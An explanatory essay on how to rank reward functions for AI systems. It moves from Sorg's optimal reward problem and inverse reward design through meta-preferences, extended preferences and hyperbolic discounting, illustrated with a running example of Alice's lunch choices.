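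Sorg gives a more extreme case, in which an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. For agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded worms and strongly penalized fish, reversing the designer's order. These agents could have learned to fish, but they would have died before the fish they caught made up for the time spent learning. For agents that lived 26,000 steps or more, the best function strongly rewarded fish and penalized eating worms. This switch came at a longer lifespan for agents that took more random actions, because they tended to eat the bait on the way to the water. Sorg points out that one can count the length of the agent's life as part of the environment or as part of what the designer values.

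In another experiment, Sorg varied how many steps ahead the agent planned. Food appeared at the end of one of three corridors, and an agent sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to foresee the reward for eating it. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead did better with an extra reward for actions they had not tried recently, because it made them search. The exception was agents that did not plan ahead at all, which moved at random whatever their reward function. For agents that planned eight or more steps ahead, no alternative beat the designer's own function. A designer therefore has a reason to prefer another function only if the machine is limited, and which function is best depends on the limitation.

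The ranking of reward functions can even change while a machine is learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example in which the designer updates the reward as the learner improves. While the learner still acts at random, the designer chooses a function that penalizes one very bad action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner stops taking that action, the next function penalizes a second one as well.

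### Working backwards from the function someone chose

If people choose a reward function for the behaviour it produces, their choice is evidence about *F*. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly. She expects only grass and dirt, and tells the robot to avoid grass where it can. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about, and if it takes her function literally, it goes straight through.

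Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the function as an observation about what she wants, made with a particular environment in mind, instead of as the definition of what she wants. They assume that a designer with true reward function $R^*$ writes down a function $\tilde{R}$ with probability

$$P(\tilde{R} \mid R^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(\xi) \mid \tilde{R}, \tilde{M}\right]\right),$$

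where $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind, $\xi$ is the course of events when the robot acts on $\tilde{R}$ there, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing. The expectation is the quantity that the designer maximises in the optimal reward problem, with $R^*$ playing the part of *F*. The two lines of work explain the gap between the designer's function and the machine's differently. Sorg's designer creates the gap on purpose, because the machine is limited, while the engineer creates it by accident, because she is.

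Suppose that Alice chooses $R_2$ over $R_1$ for the short-sighted assistant in the usual canteen. She may value lunches by her original numbers, in which case $R_2$ gets her 30 and $R_1$ gets her 14. Or she may just want as many salads as possible, in which case $R_2$ gets her 10 and $R_1$ gets her 0. With $\beta$ = 0.1, she would choose $R_2$ about 83 percent of the time under the original numbers and 73 percent of the time if she were counting salads. An assistant that initially thought these two explanations equally likely would update to 53 and 47 percent. It would have learned almost nothing about which is true, even though they recommend opposite lunches in the new canteen. A sensible assistant would therefore ask Alice which is right.

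In simulated tests, a robot that reasoned this way and planned cautiously avoided the lava. Like other methods of reward learning, inverse reward design relies on an assumption about how people err, in this case when they write reward functions. It also requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind.

### Is this circular?

One objection is that *F* is what reward learning was supposed to find. If Alice could state *F*, she could give it to any sufficiently capable machine and would have little need to learn a reward function or to rank several. Otherwise, the formula ranks functions by an unknown quantity.

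The literature gives the objection some support. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and sets aside the problem of eliciting them. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a function that represents the designer's preferences between outcomes, but says these preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximation. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) calls the true reward function unobservable, but some of its evaluations use preferences generated from a reward function in place of a real person's. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm can recover a reward function that exists, but it doesn't show whether people have one.

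The best reply is that *F* can be much more modest than a complete account of what someone wants. It can be local, covering only ten lunches in one canteen, and it can be partial, like the range of weightings that placed A above B and left C unranked. Alice can also express it by judging behaviour, without writing it down. If the assistant shows her two sample fortnights of lunches, one produced by each function, she can choose between them without knowing the answer in advance, much as contractors recognised a better backflip without being able to program one.

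This reply seems to answer the charge of circularity, but it limits what the ranking can be used for. As the lava example shows, a judgement about the usual canteen does not extend to the new one without further assumptions. Inferring *F* from her judgements also requires assuming a planner. The reply also leaves open whether the Alice of January or the Alice of June does the judging.

### Ranking by accuracy

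When Alice judges that $R_2$ describes her wants better, she is expressing a belief that may be wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik separate evaluative terms such as "better" and "worse" from terms such as "fitting" and "warranted", which concern whether a response gets things right. Alice's judgement belongs in the second group, even though it uses the word "better". She could believe that a reward function describes her accurately and still wish that it didn't.

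Here the reward functions are treated as descriptions and ranked by accuracy. The ranking is well defined once someone has chosen a measure of accuracy, but a different measure can change it. Suppose that Alice eats salad every day. If we assume that she thinks only about the present lunch, $R_1$ predicts burgers and is wrong every time, while $R_2$ is always right. If we assume that she is patient, both functions predict salad and are equally accurate. If we also count her remark that burgers taste better, $R_1$ is probably more accurate. The ranking depends on the planner we assume and the evidence we count, much as the ranking by behaviour depends on the machine and the environment.

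Reward learning assumes that a reward or utility function models human preferences well, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also observes. Comparing two reward functions as descriptions of Alice's preferences does not require this assumption. One can predict her choices and remarks better than the other even if both are poor descriptions and no true reward function exists. Better prediction therefore does not show that a function is good enough for a machine to maximise.

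### Ranking by who she would rather be

The wish to be someone with different wants is the hardest of the three preferences to define, partly because it is unclear what is being compared. A reward function is only part of a person, so Alice would need to know what else changes with it. She would probably also care how the change happened, such as whether she came to like salad through cooking lessons or through a drug given to her secretly. *preferences over non rewards*, a post on the limits of splitting a person into a planner and a reward function, notes that people can judge a situation by how it came about. It also notes that people want good experiences to happen to *them*, and suggests that personal identity may not fit easily into a planner and a reward function.

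The standpoint is no easier to settle. Scoring each possible Alice by her own reward function and choosing the highest total does not show which Alice is better off, because the totals of different reward functions have no common unit. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the lunches go on for ever. The patient Alice who has $R_1$ eats salad daily and totals 30. An Alice who had $R_2$ would also eat salad daily and would total 10. But multiplying $R_2$ by ten would raise her total to 100 without changing anything she would choose.

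Alice could instead score both lives with a single function. The two lives contain the same lunches, so $R_1$ gives each life 30 and $R_2$ gives each life 10. She might still want to be the Alice with $R_2$, who eats her salad without wishing it were a burger. If so, she cares about what it is like to have a want, which neither function scores.

A reward function does not score itself, but another function can score the state of having it. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its own reward function and so needs a way to rank the candidates. Each candidate corresponds to a goal: reward function $R_g$ gives 1 in state *g* and 0 everywhere else. The agent chooses among these goals in a higher-level decision problem, whose states include its current goal and internal condition. It ranks the possible reward functions using the value function of this higher-level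 problem, which Gershman calls a subjective function. Gershman notes that one can rewrite the two levels as a single ordinary decision problem with more detailed states. A preference over reward functions is therefore not formally paradoxical.

As an example of a subjective function, Gershman proposes expected prediction error:

$$U_g(s) = V_g(s) - \hat{V}_g(s).$$

$V_g(s)$ is the discounted reward that the agent would get from state *s* by pursuing goal *g*, and $\hat{V}_g(s)$ is its current estimate of that reward. The agent seeks goals that will turn out better than it expects. Suppose that a familiar goal has a value of 0.9, which the agent estimates correctly, and a new goal has a value of 0.5, which the agent estimates at 0.2. The difference is 0 for the familiar goal and 0.3 for the new one, so the agent takes up the new one. Once it has learned to reach that goal reliably, the difference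 disappears and the agent moves on.

An agent that can choose its own rewards might decide to find everything wonderful. Scoring goals by expected prediction error discourages this, because the agent soon expects to find everything wonderful and its score falls to zero. Gershman also considers agents that care about a mixture of value and expected prediction error, $\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha)U_g$. In the example, the agent prefers the new goal if α is below about 0.43 and the familiar one above that. A higher α also weakens the protection against self-deception, and Gershman suggests that people may differ in α and hence in how prone they are to fool themselves.

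Gershman cites some evidence that people choose goals in roughly this way. In one experiment, researchers placed a box of stickers at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those told to play followed the spiral. This fits the idea that people left to themselves pick goals that will teach them something, though children may follow spirals for other reasons. Gershman leaves open whether the theory can predict people's goals quantitatively, and has not yet turned it into a practical algorithm.

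The formalism allows almost any subjective function and does not specify which one an agent should have. Gershman says that any choice is as good as any other in the narrow technical sense, but he defends expected prediction error on five intuitive criteria. A good subjective function should lead the agent to a wide range of goals, expand that range efficiently, reuse computations the agent already performs, resist self-deception, and not depend on how the designer describes the states. These are sensible requirements for a system that must keep learning, but they have little to do with Alice's reasons. Expected prediction error would give the goal of a daily salad a score of about zero, because she already knows she can get one. If she wants to be a person who likes salad, she has to supply a different subjective function.

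## Do preferences about one's own preferences settle which ones count?

Alice's wish to be someone who simply likes salad is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. Meta-preferences can't always settle which of her conflicting tastes count, because they can support two answers or none. Philosophers have also struggled to explain why meta-preferences should have more authority than the preferences they concern. Still, they are coherent, and using them to resolve such conflicts seems natural because they express Alice's own view of what she should want.

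### Ranking statements about oneself

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory ranks propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. "Alice eats a salad" is a proposition, and so is "Alice prefers salad to burgers". Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) treats the second kind like any other, so the theory can represent a wish about tastes, which a theory that ranks only meals cannot. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

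Suppose that Alice currently prefers burgers, and that she assigns these values to four situations:

| | Eats salad | Eats burger |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers salad | 4 | 0 |
| Prefers burgers | 2 | 3 |

Given her present taste, she would rather have a burger today, because a burger is worth 3 to her and a salad is worth 2. If she expects to eat whatever she prefers nine times out of ten, then preferring salad is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6 to her, and preferring burgers is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. So she wants a burger but wishes she preferred salad, and she isn't contradicting herself, because both attitudes follow from the same four numbers.

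Amartya Sen took the idea further in *Rational Fools* (1977), where a person can rank entire sets of preferences. Someone might, for example, rank the preferences they act on below a more moral set. A more recent formal model, *Preference over preferences*, interprets preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one had it. On this reading, Alice values being willing to give up a burger for a salad. That makes meta-preferences easier to observe, but it leaves out the case where Alice already eats salad every day and only wants to stop missing burgers.

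### Why should the second level have authority?

Harry Frankfurt gave meta-preferences a larger role in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move you to act, and called the latter a second-order volition. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* retells his example of a psychologist who treats addicts. She might want to crave drugs to understand her patients, without wanting to take any. She would then have a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition.

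Frankfurt thought that persons must have second-order volitions, and he called creatures without them wantons. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires about the drug, but has no preference about which one moves him to act. An unwilling addict wants his desire not to take the drug to prevail. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt writes that when this addict gives in to the craving, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. Frankfurt also thought that people exercise free will when they bring the desires they act on into line with their second-order volitions. If he is right, an assistant that refuses to order Alice's burger because she wishes she didn't want it would be siding with Alice against a desire that merely happens to her.

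Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, objects that higher-order desires are simply further desires, with no special authority unless the person also identifies with them. If Alice wants a burger, wants a salad and wants to want salad, she has three desires instead of two, and we still need a reason to let the wish to want salad decide. Alice might also be tired of caring about her diet and want to be rid of that wish. If her second-order desire outranks the first-order ones because it is higher, then this third-order desire outranks the second-order one, and a fourth-order desire could oppose the third in turn.

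In practice the series ends, because no one has preferences at the hundredth level. But if Alice's series ends at the third level because she has never considered a fourth, that is no reason to defer to the third. Frankfurt first answered that a person can commit decisively to a desire, which makes questions about higher levels irrelevant. Watson replied that such a commitment is arbitrary if it only means refusing to go any higher (quoted in Peeters, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*).

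Frankfurt later admitted that this account had been "terribly obscure", and explained identification as a kind of decision. He compared it to checking a sum, where people stop after adding up the figures several times, even though they could always check again. As MIT OpenCourseWare explains the comparison, they need only decide that further checking isn't warranted, not judge that it would find no error. Later still, he appealed to satisfaction, roughly the absence of any inclination to change one's attitudes. Peeters argues that both accounts stop the regress but don't provide sufficient grounds for being a person.

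Frankfurt's comparison with a sum seems to help less than he hoped. A column of figures has a correct total whether or not anyone checks it, so it is reasonable to stop checking once an error is unlikely. Alice's decision is supposed to make the desire hers, and there may be no independent fact that it gets right or wrong. If there is no such fact, we still need to know why this decision should bind her when she makes the opposite one in June.

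Watson also objected that second-order volitions can have a bad origin. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them from birth to like their lives, might have second-order volitions and act on them successfully. The same could happen to the Alice whose assistant soothed her worries about her health instead of encouraging good habits. If it also made her glad to have lost those worries, her meta-preferences would endorse eating fast food. She would be perfectly satisfied, so her satisfaction would not reveal the problem. We would have to examine how her meta-preferences formed, which we could not learn from the preferences alone.

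Watson's own proposal ties freedom to practical judgement, and distinguishes what a person values from what they desire. This gives Alice's considered view of her diet more weight than a craving, because that view is a judgement about what is worth wanting. But the MIT notes point out that a person can identify with a desire they don't approve of, or even one they consider trivial. Alice might regard her fondness for burgers as entirely her own and still judge it bad for her. Her judgement that salad is better therefore shows what she values, but perhaps not which Alice she takes herself to be.

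A preference can also matter without a meta-preference behind it. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II*, Frankfurt counts children and non-human animals as wantons, which the notes call a bit stipulative. But a hungry child's wish for food surely counts, even if the child has never wondered whether it would be better not to be hungry. Second-order wishes are therefore best treated as evidence, often strong evidence, about what matters to someone. We can learn something from Alice's wish to like salad that we can't learn from her lunch orders, though the wish doesn't automatically override them.

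### When endorsement gives two answers, or none

Even if we give meta-preferences full authority, they may not settle which preferences count. In the new canteen, with its lighter burgers, Alice's original function $R_1$ makes burgers every day best, while $R_2$ makes salads best. Let us say that Alice endorses whichever of the two she would choose to have, and allow her choice to depend on the one she has now. There are four possibilities:

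| With $R_1$, she endorses | With $R_2$, she endorses | Functions she would keep |
|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Both |
| $R_2$ | $R_1$ | Neither |
| $R_1$ | $R_1$ | $R_1$ |
| $R_2$ | $R_2$ | $R_2$ |

In the top row, Alice is glad to enjoy burgers when she enjoys them and glad to prefer salad when she prefers salad, so her answer about which function should count depends on when we ask. In the next row, she wishes she liked salad when she loves burgers, and misses enjoying burgers when she loves salad. If she could change her tastes at will, she would keep switching. In the last two rows, she gives the same answer whichever function she has, so her meta-preferences settle the matter.

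Let $e(R)$ be the function that Alice endorses while she has $R$, and call $R$ stable if $e(R) = R$. If there are only two functions and exactly one is stable, she endorses that one whichever she has. With three, she may not. Suppose she endorses $R_1$ when she has $R_1$, $R_3$ when she has $R_2$, and $R_2$ when she has $R_3$. Only $R_1$ is stable, but if Alice starts with $R_2$, she would alternate between $R_2$ and $R_3$ and never choose $R_1$. A designer who picked $R_1$ because it is the only stable function would be imposing it on Alice even though she wants something else at two of the three starting points.

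The example shows that meta-preferences can fail to select one reward function even if Alice never contradicts herself at any one time, but not how often this happens. The economist David George replied to such worries in *Preference Pollution* (2001) by arguing that change occurs mostly at the first level. If that is true of Alice, her taste for burgers comes and goes while her wish to like salad remains, which puts her in the last row. George's claim seems right for someone trying to give up smoking, who wants to lose the craving both before and after a cigarette. It seems less plausible for changes such as a religious conversion, where people often come to value their new outlook along with their new desires.

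Agreement also doesn't guarantee a good answer. An employer could train people so thoroughly that they would endorse hard work whatever their other tastes were, and the table would show a unique stable function. When endorsements disagree, one answer may still be better than the other. Alice's health or relationships might give her reasons to prefer one, but then those reasons would settle the matter rather than the endorsements alone. Designers might still use her meta-preferences to limit what a machine may do to her tastes, even if they don't determine which function it should maximise.

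### Ranking a life together with the tastes to live it

If Alice would be content with either function, we can still ask which would make her better off. Her ranking of the four situations in her table is one attempt at an answer. Each situation combines a meal with the taste she would have while eating it, and she ranks all four on a single scale. Economists call preferences over such pairs extended preferences. The economist John Harsanyi used them to compare the well-being of different people, a problem with much the same structure as comparing two possible Alices.

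If people are better off to the extent that they get what they prefer, it is hard to compare one person's well-being with another's. Each person has a separate ranking, and two separate rankings don't show who is doing better. In a companion to their main paper on the subject, Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison that the rankings leave out. One is between levels of well-being, as when we say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. The other is between differences in well-being, as when we say that the gap between Victoria and the slave was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who does not. Harsanyi hoped to obtain both kinds of comparison from what people would prefer if they were choosing among whole lives, each including the preferences of the person living it.

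Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend the idea that a person can sensibly prefer to be somebody else. There is no world in which Makena, who likes meat, is identical to Laurence, who likes fish, so Makena can't sensibly rank one. But Greaves and Lederman reply that we already need to distinguish thoughts about a named person from thoughts about oneself. A deluded man called Heimson can believe that he himself is the philosopher Hume, while knowing that Heimson is not Hume. Makena can have the same kind of self-directed preference about being Laurence. She doesn't have to forget who she is, since people often prefer things they know to be false, as a sick person prefers to be well.

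Greaves and Lederman model extended preferences with pairs (*x*, *i*), where *x* is a complete possible world and *i* is the person one would be in it. The world includes everyone's preferences, so extended preferences are partly about themselves. Standard models of belief have the same feature, because their possible worlds include what people believe. Greaves and Lederman see no vicious circle in either case. Adler (2014) revises Harsanyi's account in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*. Greaves and Lederman take him to treat some extended preferences as judgements about who is better off, and they object that this abandons the project of deriving facts about well-being from preferences.

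Harsanyi also needed people's extended preferences to agree. If you would rather be Alice with $R_1$ and I would rather be Alice with $R_2$, our preferences don't show which Alice is better off. He argued that any difference in taste has causes, such as upbringing or genes, and that once we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives in the same way.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows what is wrong with this argument. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values contributing to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Even if the description of the adviser's life includes the causes of her preferences, such as her upbringing, the causes of Broome's own preferences still shape what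 he thinks of her life.

He makes the same point mathematically with someone whose taste for comfort grows with the comfort she has. If she has *h* units of comfort, she ranks possible amounts of comfort *c* and excitement *e* by

$$U = \frac{h}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{h}{100}\right)\log e.$$

Here *h* causes her preferences, while *c* and *e* are what they are about. Dividing by *h*/100 gives

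$$V = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{h}-1\right)\log e,$$

which represents exactly the same preferences at every value of *h*. It is tempting to set *h* equal to *c* and read off how well off she would be in each life. Take a life with 60 units of comfort and 45 of excitement, and another with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. Using natural logarithms, *U* gives them 3.98 and 3.93, so the first looks better. *V* gives them 6.6 and 9.8, so the second looks better. As both formulas represent her preferences equally well, neither shows which life is better for her.

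Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, considers a second argument, from identity. If you took on every characteristic of another person, nothing of your own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for you as it is for them. Broome accepts this but denies that your preferring the life makes it better, because your preference alone can hardly make the other person better off. He concludes that comparisons of well-being are incompatible with the view that all information about well-being comes from preferences. He takes this as a reason to reject the view, because he has no doubt that we can make the comparisons.

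### A trilemma for extended preferences

Greaves and Lederman agree with Broome that extended preferences differ between people, but ask whether combining them could still yield comparisons. They borrow his characters Olga, who values scholarship more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Suppose Olga would rather be an academic than a banker, and Neil the reverse. Suppose also that everyone, Olga and Neil included, would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and would rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic.

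If a life is better for someone when they prefer it, and one life is better than another when everybody would rather have it, we get these comparisons:

- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone would rather be her.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
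- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone would rather be him.

The comparisons form a circle, even though each person's preferences are consistent. Olga ranks Neil as an academic first, then herself as an academic, herself as a banker, and Neil as a banker. To avoid the circle, we seem to need the principle of acceptance, which requires everyone's extended preferences about Neil's possible lives to follow Neil's own, and those about Olga's lives to follow Olga's. The trilemma concerns what happens when we reject or try to justify this principle.

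We could reject the rule that extended preferences must respect each person's own preferences, because Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would want them frustrated if she held them. Extended preferences would then conflict with the idea they were meant to defend, that what is better for Neil depends on what Neil prefers. Or we could require rational, informed people to respect all the facts about who is better off, which include what Neil prefers for himself, and otherwise let them disagree. This keeps the rule, but it makes two lives incomparable whenever two such people disagree about which is better. If even one such person in a country of millions saw education as a curse, we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

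Finally, we could require rational, informed people to agree completely. Their preferences would then settle every comparison, but what each person would rationally prefer would depend on everybody else. Robert's ideal preferences might change if Sarah had never existed, even if he doesn't care about her, and they might have little to do with what he values now. The explanation would also be circular, because preferences would be rational if they matched the facts about well-being, but those facts would depend on rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to explaining why 1 + 1 = 2 by saying that rational people believe it, and then defining rational people as those who believe mathematical truths.

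The argument also applies to one person whose tastes change. Greaves and Lederman suggest treating Alice-with-$R_1$ and Alice-with-$R_2$ as separate "preference-slices" and comparing them as one would compare two people. This would help if we could use extended preferences to compare people, but they argue that we can't. Alice's slices probably agree more than strangers do when the change is in her taste for lunch, since they share a history and most of their values. Where the slices still disagree, as they do in the top row of the endorsement table, the same three unattractive options remain.

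### Comparing strengths needs a common scale

A designer might try to avoid these problems by adding the scores from the two functions and choosing the meal with the highest total, but the result depends on how the functions are scaled relative to each other, which they do not specify. In the new canteen, a burger gets 5 from $R_1$ and 0 from $R_2$, while a salad gets 3 and 1, so the burger wins by 5 to 4. Multiplying every number in $R_2$ by ten again changes none of Alice's choices, but it raises the salad's total to 13 and leaves the burger's at 5, so the salad wins. The salad wins whenever $R_2$ is multiplied by more than two, and nothing in Alice's behaviour under either function shows whether the right factor is above or below that.

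Adding a constant to every score that one function gives the meals would not change which meal wins, because both meals' totals would rise equally. But it could change whether Alice appears better off with $R_1$ or with $R_2$. We therefore need comparable units to add up gains and losses, and comparable levels to judge whether Alice is better off with one function than the other.

One family of proposals constructs a scale from the shape of each person's preferences. Greaves and Lederman mention measuring a meal by its position in someone's ranking, and cite a manuscript by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord on variance normalisation. This method subtracts each function's average score and divides the result by the function's standard deviation, so that every function's scores vary by the same amount over the available options. Multiplying $R_2$ by ten then makes no difference,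 because it also multiplies the standard deviation by ten.

The cost is that the result depends on which options we include. The table below shows the normalised totals in the new canteen for three menus:

| Menu | Burger | Salad | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and salad | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| The same, plus soup worth 0 under both functions | 0.43 | 1.58 | Salad |
| The same, plus cake worth 4 under $R_1$ and −3 under $R_2$ | 1.62 | −0.24 | Burger |

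Each of the last two menus adds one dish to burger and salad. Neither added dish wins, but adding soup makes the salad win and adding cake makes the burger win. The soup spreads out the scores under $R_1$, so the gap between burger and salad counts for less there. The cake does the same to $R_2$. Adding up positions in the two rankings produces the same reversal. With only two options, normalisation always gives a tie when the functions disagree, so an Alice who slightly prefers burgers would have as much influence as one who finds salad revolting. One could calculate the variance over all possible meals instead of today's menu, but someone would then have to decide what counts as a possible meal and how much weight each gets.

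Greaves and Lederman also suggest that there may be basic facts about how strongly people want things, which don't reduce to facts about which things they prefer to others. We do say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. This suits a case like Alice's, since she may remember how badly she used to want burgers. Daniel Hausman objects, in an argument described in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, that an account based on preferences has no evidence for a common measure. Such an account excludes feelings and substantive theories of what is good for people, and using comparisons of well-being would make it circular. The objection is strong against anyone who accepts those restrictions, and it gives the rest of us a reason to consider Alice's feelings and health as well as her preferences.

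We may not need an exact scale. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes an incomplete ranking of people's physical and mental states, and argues that this fits our intuitions about changes in a person's psychological identity as well as comparisons between people. Suppose we know only that one unit of $R_2$ is worth between 1 and 10 units of $R_1$ to Alice. The salad's total is then between 4 and 13, and the burger's is 5, so we can't rank them. But both beat the soup, which gets 0 at every exchange rate in the range.

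## Can a person be modelled as a single agent?

Alice decides at breakfast to have a salad for lunch, orders a burger at noon and regrets it by two o'clock. We can model her as one agent who made a mistake, or as two agents acting at different times. One agent with a few known biases is usually the simpler model, and it often predicts well. But both models can fit the same behaviour and still lead to different recommendations for her lunch. A modeller also has to decide what counts as part of the agent. Alice's hunger, for example, could be part of what she wants or part of her situation.

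### Conflict over short periods

The economist Thomas Schelling studied the tricks people use to control their own later behaviour, which he called self-command. Someone who expects to switch off the alarm and go back to sleep puts the clock across the room. A smoker trying to quit throws away the cigarettes, then goes out a few hours later to buy more. Schelling noticed that people use the same tactics on themselves as on others, such as removing opportunities, setting penalties and asking friends not to give in. Alice uses such a tactic when she tells her assistant to refuse her later requests for fast food.

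The psychiatrist George Ainslie traced such conflicts to the way people discount delayed rewards. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *d*) of its full value. Suppose that someone can have $100 on a certain day or $110 the day after:

| When they choose | Present value of $100 | Present value of $110 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the first payment | 3.23 | 3.44 |
| 9 days before | 10 | 10 |
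| On the day | 100 | 55 |

A month ahead they prefer to wait for the $110, but on the day they take the $100. The discount factor γ used so far never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay multiplies the value by γ. The $110 is worth 1.1γ times as much as the $100, however far away both are.

Ainslie described self-control as bargaining between a person's successive motives. Suppose that a burger is worth 6 to Alice when she eats it, and a salad is worth 10 when she feels its benefit the next day, but she divides each value by one plus the delay in days. At noon she prefers the burger, by 6 to 5. For tomorrow's lunch she prefers the salad, by 3.33 to 3, so every day she plans to start eating salad tomorrow. But suppose she believes that today's choice will set a precedent for the next three lunches. She is then choosing between four burgers, worth 12.5 to her now, and four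 salads, worth 12.83, so she eats the salad. The bargain holds only while she expects to keep it later, and eating a burger today would weaken that expectation. She may also look for loopholes, such as telling herself that a burger sets no precedent if today is her birthday.

None of this requires two reward functions. Alice has the same values and the same discount curve at every lunch, and the conflict arises because the burger is immediate at noon but was not at breakfast. An inner struggle is therefore not enough to show that a person contains two agents who want different things.

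### One agent with a bias

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the person a single utility function *U*, which plays the part of a reward function, and attribute the rest to false beliefs, noise and hyperbolic discounting. When the person considers taking action *a* in state *s* after a delay *d*, the expected utility is

$$\mathrm{EU}_{d}(s,a)=\frac{1}{1+kd}\,U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{d+1}(s',a')\right],$$

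where *k* sets how steeply they discount, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and the action they expect to take there. Two kinds of planner differ only in how they predict *a*′. A naive planner assumes that she will go on weighing things as she does now. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that she will give full weight to whatever is immediate when she gets there.

In the main example, a diner walks to a vegetarian café past a donut shop. Suppose *k* is 1, and the donut is worth 10 and the café 24 when she reaches them. The shortest route takes six steps and passes the donut shop after three. At the start, the discounted value of the café is 24/7 ≈ 3.4 and that of the donut is 10/4 = 2.5, so a naive diner sets off for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 10 and the café 24/4 = 6, so she goes in. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes an eight-step route that avoids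 the shop. At the start, the café is then worth 24/9 ≈ 2.7 to her, which is more than the 2.5 for the donut she would end up with on the shorter route.

Evans and colleagues work backwards from the diner's path to infer what she wants. Their algorithm calculates how well each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of planner explains the path. In one test, the diner ate donuts on two trips and took the long way round to the café on a third. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise.

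The researchers then asked people to interpret the same maps. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 percent thought that the diner preferred the café. The reported 95 percent interval was 47 to 61 percent, so the experiment doesn't establish that most people agree with the algorithm, but it does suggest that many did more than count visits. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café twice gave their highest ratings to explanations in which she gave in to temptation or avoided it. People who hadn't seen those earlier choices more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, for example that she didn't know a nearer donut shop was open.

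These results show that the algorithm interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct. The diner was fictional, so there was no fact about what she wanted. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and make it a priority to find a standard other than human judgement. Their model also defines the diner's preference as her utility before discounting, which favours what she wanted at the start of the walk over what she wanted at the shop door.

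### Two agents with different wants

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, instead model the user of an online platform as two decision-makers. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In the model, system 1 reacts to each item as it comes, and system 2 thinks ahead. If an item appeals to system 1, which happens with probability *p*, the user automatically continues to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay on the platform.

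While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth $\bar{v}$ to it on average, and the time spent on an item costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability *q*. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items viewed *T* and the expected net value to system 2 *S* are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

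The first term in each formula covers the items viewed while system 2 is interested. The second covers the items that system 1 adds afterwards, which are worth nothing to system 2 and cost it *W* each. System 2 foresees all this and stays away if the total would be negative. With $\bar{v}$ = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the results are these:

| *p* | Items viewed | Net value to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
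| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

A platform that can adjust only *p* and sees only how long people stay will raise *p* to 0.8, where the visit is worth nothing to system 2. If it raises *p* any further, the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever *p* is the only thing that varies. The platform in their model does this while trying to make users happy, because it takes long visits as a sign that it has succeeded.

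More generally, they prove that if the content that keeps people longest isn't best for them, it has a higher *p* or holds system 2's interest for longer while giving it less value per item. The second can happen without any impulsiveness. A short tutorial with an average value of 3 per video and *q* = 0.5 takes two videos and yields a net value of 4. A padded one with an average value of 1.5 and *q* = 0.8 takes five videos and yields 2.5. But if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising viewing time comes close to maximising value.

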